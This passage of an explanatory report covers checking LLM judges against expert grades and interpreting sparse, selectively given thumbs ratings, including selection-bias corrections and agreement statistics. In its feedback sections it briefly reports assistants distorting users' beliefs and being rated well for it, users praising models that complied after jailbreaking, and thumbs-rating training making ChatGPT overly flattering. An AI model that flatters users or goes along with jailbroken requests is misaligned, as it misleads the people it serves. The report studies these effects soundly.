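The kappa test is there to catch constant leniency, which correlation misses. Suppose the experts score three answers 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while the judge scores them 0.5, 1 and 1. The scores correlate perfectly, but the share of answers marked fully correct is 67% for the judge and 0% for the experts.

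GPT-4o and gpt-5-chat both passed the correlation test, at 0.818 and 0.809, but failed the kappa test, at 0.728 and 0.720 against the experts' 0.801. These two judges ranked the answers reasonably well but often gave different grades from the experts. All 18 judges that failed the correlation test would have failed the kappa test too, so the kappa test alone would have excluded the same judges. Correlation is still worth reporting because it helps a team tell a badly calibrated judge from one that can't recognise good answers.

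A reference doesn't always make a small judge reliable. Qwen 2.5 7B had one here and reached a kappa of only 0.532. But larger judges were not always better, since a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters came closest to typical human agreement, well ahead of some much larger models.

When studies report the direction of the judge's errors, the judge is usually too lenient. *BLUEX v2* (2026) compares a judge called Sabiá with two human reviewers on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. The reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. The judge's most common error was accepting something the reviewers had rejected.

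Leniency does the most harm when it depends on the quality of the answer, because a judge that is generous mainly to poor answers makes a real improvement look smaller than it is. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a university chatbot that answers questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 graded its answers to 43 questions for correctness, from 0 to 2. The people's average was 1.24 and the judge's was 1.44, with a kappa of only 0.144. When they graded answers from a better-performing setup of the same underlying model, the people's average rose to 1.43 and kappa to 0.463, but the judge's average rose much less. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test used only 43 questions. The judge also graded using retrieved policy passages, so the effect may differ for a judge that works from a reference answer.

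A lenient judge can still have high overall agreement with humans when bad answers are rare. In one check in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge labelled 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, as faithful or unfaithful descriptions. It agreed with the researchers on 102 (97%), but it labelled every response faithful and so missed all three unfaithful ones. Kappa for this sample is 0 because a judge that always gives the same label does no better than chance. A test of whether a judge can detect bad answers should therefore include plenty of them.

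### Consistent but wrong

Consistent grades across repeated runs, which teams often find reassuring, don't show that a judge is accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. The raters agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement doesn't explain the result. Llama, the more consistent judge, was less accurate than Qwen and scored 23 points too high on average.

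Those judges were small and had no reference, so we can infer little from the correlations about a modern judge with a good reference. But a modern judge can still be consistent without being accurate. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o reason through each grade several times and take the majority verdict. With random replacements on SciQ, its accuracy still fell by 65.4 points, compared with 66.2 points for a single attempt. Majority voting reduces random errors, but here the judge made the same error each time.

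Agreement between different judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Tiwari's two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 criteria for grading health answers. Pairs of these judges agreed on 84% to 91% of the criteria, and at least one judge disagreed with the others on about 18%. A team can have a person check those grades first. Unanimous grades need some spot checks too, since all three judges could make the same mistake.

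### Results with newer judges

The newest judges in the four main studies are from the GPT-5 family, released in August 2025. Results with later models are encouraging but uneven. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators graded answers from four leading models by the same criteria. Kappa ranged from 0.815 to 0.877, and the judge ranked the models in the same order as the annotators. It scored all four slightly higher than the annotators did, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest difference, 2.0 points, was for its own answers, though a gap this small could easily be chance.

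The medical judges in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* were much less predictable. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other (67%). Claude and GPT-5, using the same rubric, agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. But Claude was the best judge on two other tasks, agreeing with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. A team therefore needs to compare judges with experts on a sample of its own questions, rather than rely on a judge's reputation or its results on other people's questions.

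Even excellent agreement between the judge and experts would not explain users' thumbs ratings. Krumdick and colleagues' analysts failed any response that contained an error, but a user who needed only the correct part might have been happy with it.

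## What does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down record, and who leaves one?

Thumbs buttons often come without a question, so users decide what they are rating. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try a prototype feedback tool. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. Some participants whose scenario involved a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact support. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but thumbs-down counts may miss some of the worst failures.

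A click also records an opinion at one moment. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined the 2023 version of ChatGPT, in which users could not change their feedback after submitting it. If a shop's buttons work the same way, a shopper who gives a thumbs-up to a misleading answer can't take it back when the wrong product arrives.

### What users react to

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of nine signs that a user is dissatisfied, adapted from earlier work in which GPT-4 looked for patterns in conversations that already had thumbs ratings. The list includes factual errors, style, insufficient detail and unrealistic expectations. A closeness score should reflect factual errors and some missing detail. It will mostly not reflect style, because developers usually tell the judge to accept different wording.

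Users can only mark down the errors they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. A language model flagged those that might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Those users probably didn't know anything had gone wrong. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret. The flagging was imperfect and these conversations are very different from questions about refunds, but the misinformed Trendyol shoppers were in a similar position to the users who adopted false beliefs.

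Users may also praise an answer that the developer would consider a failure. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of chat logs for praise and complaints. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate ones. In the collection from Chatbot Arena, many of the praised replies followed "jailbreaking" (attempts to get a model to do something harmful that it would normally refuse). Users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

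Liu and colleagues studied written feedback rather than thumbs ratings. A model can read a message like "great, keep going" and may respond to it, but a thumbs-up normally has no effect on the rest of the conversation. Users therefore have less reason to click one to influence the model's later answers, although they might still do so to reward the model for complying.

There is less evidence about correct but unwelcome answers, such as "Your warranty expired in March". Refusals are the nearest case in the chat logs, although unlike the warranty answer, they withhold help. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. The best hint is OpenAI's report that training on thumbs ratings helped make ChatGPT overly flattering in 2025, which suggests that users reward agreeable answers.

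### Expectations

Users also judge an answer against what they expected. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this by varying which model people were told they were using. Each of 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Beforehand, they saw a page that described their actual model, a better one from the same family or a worse one from the same family, with 54 people in each group. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

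Before the tasks, participants who had been told to expect a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those told to expect a worse one. On a 5-point scale for usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. Both gaps narrowed after the tasks but did not close. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work, which depended on the actual model, with no detectable effect from the description.

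The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The coefficients are standardised, so 0.47 means that a predictor value one standard deviation higher was associated with a change 0.47 standard deviations higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
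| Growth in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

These numbers probably exaggerate the contrast. GPT-5's quality scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.30, about the same as the human raters' correlation with each other. Noise of that size pushes a coefficient towards zero. The other two predictors came from the same people as the ratings, and someone in a good mood may answer all the questions more generously. The title's claim that users rate the pitch and not the product is therefore too strong, but the experiment shows that a description can change people's ratings of the same model.

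The study used questionnaires about a whole session, so it doesn't show how much expectations affect a thumbs rating of one answer. It is still a reason for caution when comparing ratings before and after a launch, because thumbs ratings may change if the company advertises the new version as a breakthrough, even if the answers stay the same.

### Who clicks

Very few users leave a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it but rated only around 200 replies. These ratings covered 0.6% of turns and appeared in 2% of conversations. Users of Amazon's chatbot rated a larger share of answers, roughly 3%.

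People who leave thumbs ratings are probably not typical users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, though the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who explained why they had never given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. The researchers recruited part of the sample from people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show what share of all users leave ratings.

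The product's design also affects which ratings users leave. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features, of which 32 collected feedback. Nearly all of those 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some accepted both kinds on their websites but only negative feedback on phones. A company could therefore change its share of thumbs-up ratings by redesigning its app, without changing any answers.

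Zhao and colleagues suspected that strong feelings prompt people to click. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) gives a similar warning about feedback buttons that wait for a click. These buttons also collect fewer responses than direct requests. A team's average rating could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether very satisfied or very dissatisfied users are more common among those who click.

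### Opposite biases in two services

The table compares three services. The last column is an estimate of what the share would be if everyone had given a rating.

| Service | Positive share of ratings | Estimate for all users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung live chat | 79.7% | about 51% |
| Unnamed AI system | 34% | 83% |
| Claude | 79.8% | none |

The Samsung figures come from *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018), which studied about 167,000 customer-service chats with human agents. A survey at the end asked for one to five stars, and 16.2% of customers answered. Of those, 79.7% gave at least three stars, which the researchers counted as not dissatisfied. They trained a neural network to recognise dissatisfied customers from the text and timing of the rated chats, then applied it to the unrated ones. It classified only 45.5% of the non-raters as not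 dissatisfied. Combining raters and non-raters gives an estimate of about 51% for all customers.

If these estimates are right, about 25% of satisfied customers answered the survey, but only 7% of dissatisfied customers did. Park and colleagues suggest that some very dissatisfied customers left the chat.

The network's mistakes probably explain some, but not all, of the gap between raters and non-raters. Its published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly labelled about a fifth of the customers who were not dissatisfied as dissatisfied. At that error rate, it would have classified roughly 33% of raters as dissatisfied, when only 20.3% were. That is still well below the 54.5% it found among non-raters. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how the non-raters felt. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats, and the network's agreement with their majority verdict was weak (kappa = 0.296).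 It is plausible that non-raters had worse experiences, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The unnamed AI system shows the opposite pattern. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report that only 34% of its ratings were positive, while an estimated 83% of its answers were good. The 83% figure is not a measurement either, because it comes from an earlier version of the correction method described below. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

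The two services collected ratings in different ways, which may be part of the explanation. Samsung's agents asked for a rating just after spending a quarter of an hour helping the customer, while someone who gets a good answer from an AI system has little reason to look for a thumbs-up button.

Claude's ratings were about as positive as Samsung's, with 79.8% thumbs-up among the 563,612 ratings in Sharma and colleagues' sample. The two sets of ratings may still be biased in different directions, because the share of positive ratings doesn't show whether satisfied or unsatisfied users were more likely to click. Claude's share could arise if 95% of users were satisfied and the unsatisfied ones clicked more, or if 60% were satisfied and they clicked more.

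Written comments don't reliably show which way clicks are biased. In the Google study, about 7% of developers' messages had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. In the logs behind *WildFeedback*, 13,582 conversations contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained signs of satisfaction. Nam and colleagues point out that users often have to say what is wrong with an answer to get a better one, but have no similar need to give praise. Users don't have this reason to complain when clicking a button leaves the answer unchanged.

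Each team therefore has to find out whether selective rating makes the average rating for its own product too high or too low. Selective rating can also distort the correlation between closeness scores and thumbs ratings.

### Correcting the average by topic

Statisticians call ratings like these "missing not at random", because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Collecting more of them doesn't reduce the bias. If unhappy users are twice as likely to click as happy ones, a million ratings will be as biased as a thousand.

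Part of the problem is easy to correct if some topics attract more ratings than others. Suppose half of the help desk's 10,000 questions are about refunds and half are about printers, and the 400 ratings are divided like this:

| Topic | Questions | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds | 5,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Printers | 5,000 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
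| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The overall share is 75% because three quarters of the ratings are about printers. But printers account for only half of the questions, so each topic should have a weight of one half:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

This matches the true satisfaction rate in the example. The method is called post-stratification, and pollsters use it when their sample contains, say, too many older people.

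Morandi and Viswanathan, of the technology company Cisco, built their model on this method. First, a program groups questions with similar meanings into topics. A statistical model then estimates the satisfaction rate for each topic. For topics with few ratings, it moves the estimate towards the average of all topics, so that a few unrepresentative ratings don't make a topic look bad. Finally, it weights each topic's estimate by the topic's share of all questions.

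Reweighting by topic assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to click. In the example, both groups would have to click on 2% of the refund answers and 6% of the printer answers. This often won't be true. A user whose printer still doesn't work may be much more likely to click than one whose printer now works.

A survey of US federal employees shows how this assumption can fail. Reweighting by group had suggested that satisfaction had little effect on who responded. However, *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) compared people who responded on different days and concluded that satisfaction strongly affected whether employees took part.

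### Why the clicks alone are not enough

The difficulty is clear from the printer questions. Let n be the number of answers, q the share of users who were satisfied, r₊ the share of satisfied users who click, and r₋ the share of dissatisfied users who click. If everyone clicks honestly, the expected counts are:

thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋

The team knows n and both counts, but not q, r₊ or r₋. With two equations and three unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. Each row of this table gives exactly 210 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down from 5,000 answers.

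| Users satisfied (q) | Satisfied users who click (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who click (r₋) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 87.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

Topic reweighting always chooses the middle row, because it assumes that the two click rates are equal. To choose correctly, the team needs to know their ratio, κ = r₋ / r₊. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

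q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

The true odds of satisfaction are the odds among the ratings multiplied by κ. If dissatisfied printer users are three times as likely to click as satisfied ones, κ is 3 and the true odds are 3 × 210/90 = 7 to 1, or 87.5% satisfied, as shown in the last row.

Morandi and Viswanathan deal with the missing information by giving the model two loose priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can readily adjust. One is that satisfied users click about 7% of the time, and the other is that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. Both values can vary between topics. The model has no such prior for the satisfaction rate.

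### How well the correction worked

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the clicks for the test, using 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10. They counted a user as satisfied if the answer scored 7 or more, so the true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. The program sorted about half of the answers into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the rest. For each topic, they drew a click rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a value of κ between 1 and a chosen maximum.

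The table shows how far each estimate was from the true rate, in percentage points.

| Maximum κ | Plain share of thumbs-up | Topic reweighting | Model with prior beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error as 4 to 13 points for the model and 25 to 43 for the plain share. Judging by the first row, the 25 seems to be a slip for 2.5. The model was much more accurate than the plain share when dissatisfied users clicked more often than satisfied ones, but less accurate when both groups clicked equally often.

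The corrected figure is also uncertain. With a maximum κ of 10, the plain share was 26% and the model's estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats with new simulated clicks, the interval always contained the true rate. But an interval that wide is of little use to a team that wants to know whether satisfaction fell by five points last month.

The test also favoured the model because it matched the model's prior beliefs. Click rates were drawn evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the same as the prior. κ was never below 1, which fits the belief that dissatisfied users click more. At Samsung, satisfied customers seem to have given feedback more often. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 there would raise the estimate from 80% to 91%, when the figure for all customers was probably closer to 51%.

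Morandi and Viswanathan say teams can set the prior beliefs from their own dashboards. Their shortcut is to assume that half of users are satisfied, which makes κ the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. They argue this isn't circular, because the beliefs are loose enough to allow other satisfaction rates. But putting that κ into the formula above gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, whatever the counts are. Loose beliefs widen the interval without supplying the missing information.

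A team has to get that information from a source other than the clicks. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of interactions that people have graded. Since expert grades don't measure satisfaction, the team would also have to ask some of the users who didn't click.

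## How are scores matched with ratings, and which statistic describes the link?

To compare closeness scores with thumbs ratings, a team needs answers that have both a reference and a rating. Most teams start with almost none, because users rate answers to their own questions, while references are usually written for a fixed set of test questions. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) gives typical numbers for a tool that answers questions about scientific papers. In nine weeks of public use, the tool received about 30,200 questions but only 2,433 thumbs ratings, of which 85% were positive and about 365 were negative. None of the questions came with a reference, and writing one would take an expert a long time because the tool's answers average 2,400 words.

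A team can solve this by having experts write references for rated answers, using a human agent's reply as the reference, or reusing the reference from a similar question. If none of these is possible, the team can still compare averages.

### Writing references for rated answers

The most direct method is to take a sample of rated answers and have experts write a reference for each question. The experts shouldn't see the assistant's answer or its rating, because they might copy from the answer or react to the rating. They should follow the policy that applied when the user asked. Writing references for the help desk's 400 rated answers would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

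Notes are quicker to write than full answers. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes a prompt that has the judge grade an answer from 1 to 10, mainly by how well it follows an expert's suggestion, which can be a list of key points or of mistakes to avoid. The prompt also tells the judge to use its own knowledge of what makes an answer accurate, complete and clear. It is better to leave that instruction out for a closeness score.

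A prompt can also make the judge put too much weight on similarity to the expert's text. In *AI University* (2025), which describes a learning assistant for an engineering course, one judge picks which of two answers is closer to the professor's, based only on whether they use the same terms, order and examples. This measures how much a model sounds like the professor, which matters little to students who never see the professor's answer.

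### Using a human agent's reply

Support teams already have thousands of human-written answers that can serve as references. In *SkillForge* (2026), a study of cloud technical support, the judge compares the assistant's reply with the main action in a human expert's reply, ignoring greetings and sign-offs, and labels it consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. On a sample labelled by two experts, the judge's labels matched their consensus more than 90% of the time.

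A correct human reply can still be an unfair reference, because the person may have seen records that the assistant can't open. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) studied support for a referral programme. A language model checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 operator replies against the documents and customer records available to the assistant. It could verify 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records.

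Stoianov and colleagues count only the verified claims when they train their assistant, which discourages it from making things up. A team that wants to predict satisfaction should probably keep the other claims in the reference too, provided they are true. A customer who asks when a bonus will arrive is disappointed by an answer without a date, whether or not the assistant could have looked it up. The training experiments also support keeping these claims. When the reward covered all the operators' claims, a judge found that the assistant addressed 72.6% of customers' needs, compared with 68.3% when the reward covered only verified claims. However, it also hallucinated more often, in 39.1% of text answers instead of 32.5%.

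Imitating operators more closely doesn't guarantee better results with customers. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of the assistant to follow operators' answer templates, and it did so better than their final version in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. In a live trial, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the final version closed 84.4%. The template version also hallucinated much more often, so its style may not be the reason it closed fewer conversations, and a closed conversation doesn't always mean a satisfied customer.

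### The DNV help desk

A trial at DNV, a company that certifies ships, shows in more detail how a team can match AI answers with human replies. DNV's case handlers answer technical questions from ship managers and owners, and in the trial they could press a button to get an AI draft. The system searched about 600,000 past cases for the three most similar questions and gave them, with their replies, to GPT-3.5, which wrote the draft. The handler could edit the draft or ignore it before sending a reply. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) used the sent reply as the reference and scored how close the draft came to it.

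They began with every inquiry from May and June 2024:

| Step | Cases removed | Cases left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inquiries | | 13,794 |
| Keep cases with both a draft and a reply | 6,733 | 7,061 |
| Keep cases with exactly one draft | 4,647 | 2,414 |
| Remove cases with no content after text cleaning | 108 | 2,306 |

Only 17% of the inquiries remained. The filter in the third row removed so many inquiries because handlers could generate several drafts and combine them, which made it unclear which draft to compare with the reply. A handler who asks for a second draft may well have disliked the first, so the filter could have removed many of the worst drafts.

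GPT-4o then rated each pair from 1 to 7 for similarity of language, similarity of interpretation and overall similarity. Bach and colleagues averaged the three ratings, repeated the process three times and averaged the results. The mean score was 3.63, but many drafts scored 1 or 2 and another large group scored around 6. The low-scoring drafts often contained generic text, such as a request for more context. The language rating makes up a third of the score, so a draft loses points when the handler merely rephrases it. A team that cares only about content should leave that rating out.

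As a cross-check, the researchers turned each draft and reply into embeddings and measured their similarity, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's scores. This is good evidence that the judge's scores weren't arbitrary, but both methods can miss a small edit that changes the meaning. Bach and colleagues imagine a draft that tells a customer no additional forms are needed, and a handler who adds "at this stage". The texts remain very similar, but the customer now knows that more forms may follow. The researchers also tried to grade a few cases by hand, but found the questions too specialised, so there is no expert check of the judge.

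A more basic problem with using the DNV replies as references is that handlers could read the draft before writing them. A reply edited from the draft is not an independent reference. If a busy handler sends a poor draft unchanged, the draft gets a perfect score. In another of Bach and colleagues' examples, a customer asks which documents to submit for a cargo claim, and the draft only asks questions in return. If the handler sends it with few changes, its score is high even though the customer still has no list. It is hard to tell how often this happened. Of 51 handlers who had used the drafts and answered a survey, 36 said they modified them extensively and 3 said they didn't modify them at all. DNV could get independent references by generating drafts for questions that handlers had already answered without one.

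DNV also had no thumbs ratings to match with the scores. In its survey, 51 case handlers who used the drafts gave their general opinions of them. Of these, 44 disagreed that the drafts were accurate, yet 40 intended to keep using them. Such opinions can't be linked to individual drafts. Thumbs buttons for customers wouldn't have provided ratings of the drafts either, because customers saw only the reply that the handler sent.

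A human reply is more useful when a user rates the assistant's answer and then asks for a person, because the person's reply can serve as a reference for the rated answer. However, the assistant will have failed in most of these conversations, so few of the ratings will be thumbs-up.

### Borrowing a reference from a similar question

A company with a bank of approved answers can search it for the stored question closest to each rated one, usually by comparing embeddings. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) matched questions from the web with similar questions from standard tests this way. They then gave the models the test questions, which had known answers, so a loose match only made the mix of topics slightly less realistic. A help desk needs much closer matches because it grades an answer to the user's own question. "How long does a refund take?" and "How long do I have to ask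 for a refund?" look similar but need different references.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) shows that embedding similarity alone can match a question to the wrong stored answer. The system answers questions about business data and reuses stored answers when it can. Of 200 test questions, 146 resembled a stored question but needed a different answer, for instance because they concerned another region or period. Similarity alone would have accepted all 146. With further checks on such details, the system rejected all of them and still recognised 47 of the 54 real matches. Ordinary traffic probably contains a smaller share of near misses, but a stricter similarity threshold may not remove them. *KGCache* (2026) describes a system that reuses facts retrieved for earlier questions. On one of two question sets, at every threshold that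 produced matches, some matches returned different facts from those the new question would have retrieved.

The team should therefore have a person or a language model confirm that the borrowed reference answers the user's question, and drop the pair if there is doubt, because losing a data point is better than adding a wrong score. The remaining answers will mostly be about common questions, so the result may not hold for unusual ones.

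### Comparing only averages

All of these methods allow an answer-level comparison, which tests whether individual answers with higher scores get better ratings. A system-level comparison uses one average score and one average rating for each model or version, so the scores and ratings can come from different questions.

Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared 11 versions of an assistant that helps customers of the bank Nubank find out where their new card is. Their customer measure was based on how likely people said they were to recommend the service just after using it. The two versions with the largest drops in the failure rate measured by the judges, of 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains on the customer measure, of about 37 points. Those judges used written criteria rather than references, but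 a team could make the same comparison with closeness scores. Ni and colleagues, also working at system level, found that model rankings from their questions had a correlation of 0.93 with rankings from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, and 0.96 for a harder subset of the questions.

These results don't show that scores can identify which individual answers users liked. A new version might score higher because it is more accurate, and get better ratings because it can order a replacement card. The average score and average rating would then rise together even if scores and ratings were unrelated within each version.

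### Statistics for a yes/no score

Suppose the help desk has paired all 400 of its rated answers with references, and the judge labels each answer only as a match or no match.

| | Matches the reference | Does not match | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 275 | 125 | 400 |

Answers that matched the reference got a thumbs-up 82% of the time (225 of 275), and the others 60% (75 of 125). So matching and ratings are linked, but four common statistics describe the link quite differently. All four need confidence intervals because only 100 answers got a thumbs-down.

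The simplest is agreement, the share of answers for which the verdict and the rating point the same way:

agreement = (225 + 50) / 400 = 69%

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always returned "match" would agree with all 300 thumbs-up and so reach 75%, although its verdicts would contain no information. Real judges can score below this kind of baseline. One of Gupta and colleagues' judges, which used a short hand-written prompt, agreed with experts 68.9% of the time on a task where always giving the more common label would have scored 77.8%. That test had only about 27 examples.

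Cohen's kappa, familiar from the expert validations, compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement expected from the two overall rates:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the judge labels 68.75% of answers a "match", and users give a thumbs-up to 75%. If verdicts and ratings were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6875 × 0.75 + 0.3125 × 0.25 = 59.4% of answers. Kappa is (0.6875 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.23. The judge that labels every answer a "match" has a kappa of 0.

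The judge that labelled every response faithful had high agreement but a kappa of 0, and smaller gaps between agreement and kappa are common. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked two kinds of label on 200 conversations. They agreed 96.5% of the time on the first kind, with a kappa of 0.927, and 94.9% of the time on the second, with a kappa of only 0.561. For the second kind, 94% of all their judgments were "correct". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar gap for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511.

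For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when agreement is high and one label is rare. These measures can suit two annotators applying the same labels, but with thumbs ratings they would wrongly rank the judge that always outputs "match" above the help desk's judge. With two labels, PABAK is 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.50 for the judge that always outputs "match" and 0.38 for the help desk's. AC1 gives 0.68 and 0.48.

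The phi coefficient, which machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. It runs from −1 to 1:

phi = (225 × 50 − 75 × 50) / √(300 × 100 × 275 × 125) = 0.23

Phi and kappa are nearly equal here because the share of matches is close to the share of thumbs-up. They differ more when the judge is much stricter or much more lenient than the users.

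AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random thumbs-up answer outscores a random thumbs-down answer, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The help desk has 300 × 100 = 30,000 such pairs:

- The thumbs-up answer scores higher in 225 × 50 = 11,250 pairs.
- The two tie in 225 × 50 + 75 × 50 = 15,000 pairs.
- The thumbs-down answer scores higher in 75 × 50 = 3,750 pairs.

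AUC = (11,250 + 0.5 × 15,000) / 30,000 = 0.625

For a yes/no score, this equals balanced accuracy, the average of the share of thumbs-up answers the judge labels "match" (75%) and the share of thumbs-down answers it labels "no match" (50%). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for choosing judges because favouring the more common label doesn't raise a judge's result.

The next table keeps those two success rates fixed and changes only the share of thumbs-up.

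| | 50% thumbs-up | 75% thumbs-up | 95% thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 63% | 69% | 74% |
| Agreement if always "match" | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Phi | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Thumbs-down among non-matching answers | 67% | 40% | 10% |

The judge separates the two groups equally well in every column, but only AUC stays the same. This matters if experts write references for equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, which is a sensible use of their time. Agreement and kappa from that sample would apply to the first column, even if 95% of the product's ratings were positive.

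AUC has a weakness too. As the last row shows, two products can have the same AUC even though 40% of the non-matching answers have a thumbs-down in one and only 10% in the other. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* makes this objection and prefers phi, but phi doesn't give the percentage either. It is clearer to report both AUC, which measures how well the score separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down answers, and the share of thumbs-down among the answers the judge flags. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* similarly considers how many bad responses a judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. At the help desk, the judge catches half of the thumbs-down answers and flags a quarter of the thumbs-up ones.

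### Statistics for a graded score

A graded score needs a different calculation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and describe the usual practice as kappa for categories and correlation for continuous scores. Comparing graded scores with thumbs ratings fits neither case neatly, because the score has several levels and the rating has two.

Suppose a more detailed judge splits the help desk's 275 matching answers into full and partial matches:

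| Grade | Score | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full match | 1 | 150 | 25 | 86% |
| Partial match | 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| No match | 0 | 75 | 50 | 60% |

The point-biserial correlation is the Pearson correlation between a graded score and a yes/no rating:

r = (M₊ − M₋) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

M₊ and M₋ are the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of thumbs-up. Here the averages are 0.625 and 0.375, and s is 0.428, so r = 0.25 / 0.428 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.25. If the score is yes/no, r is the phi coefficient.

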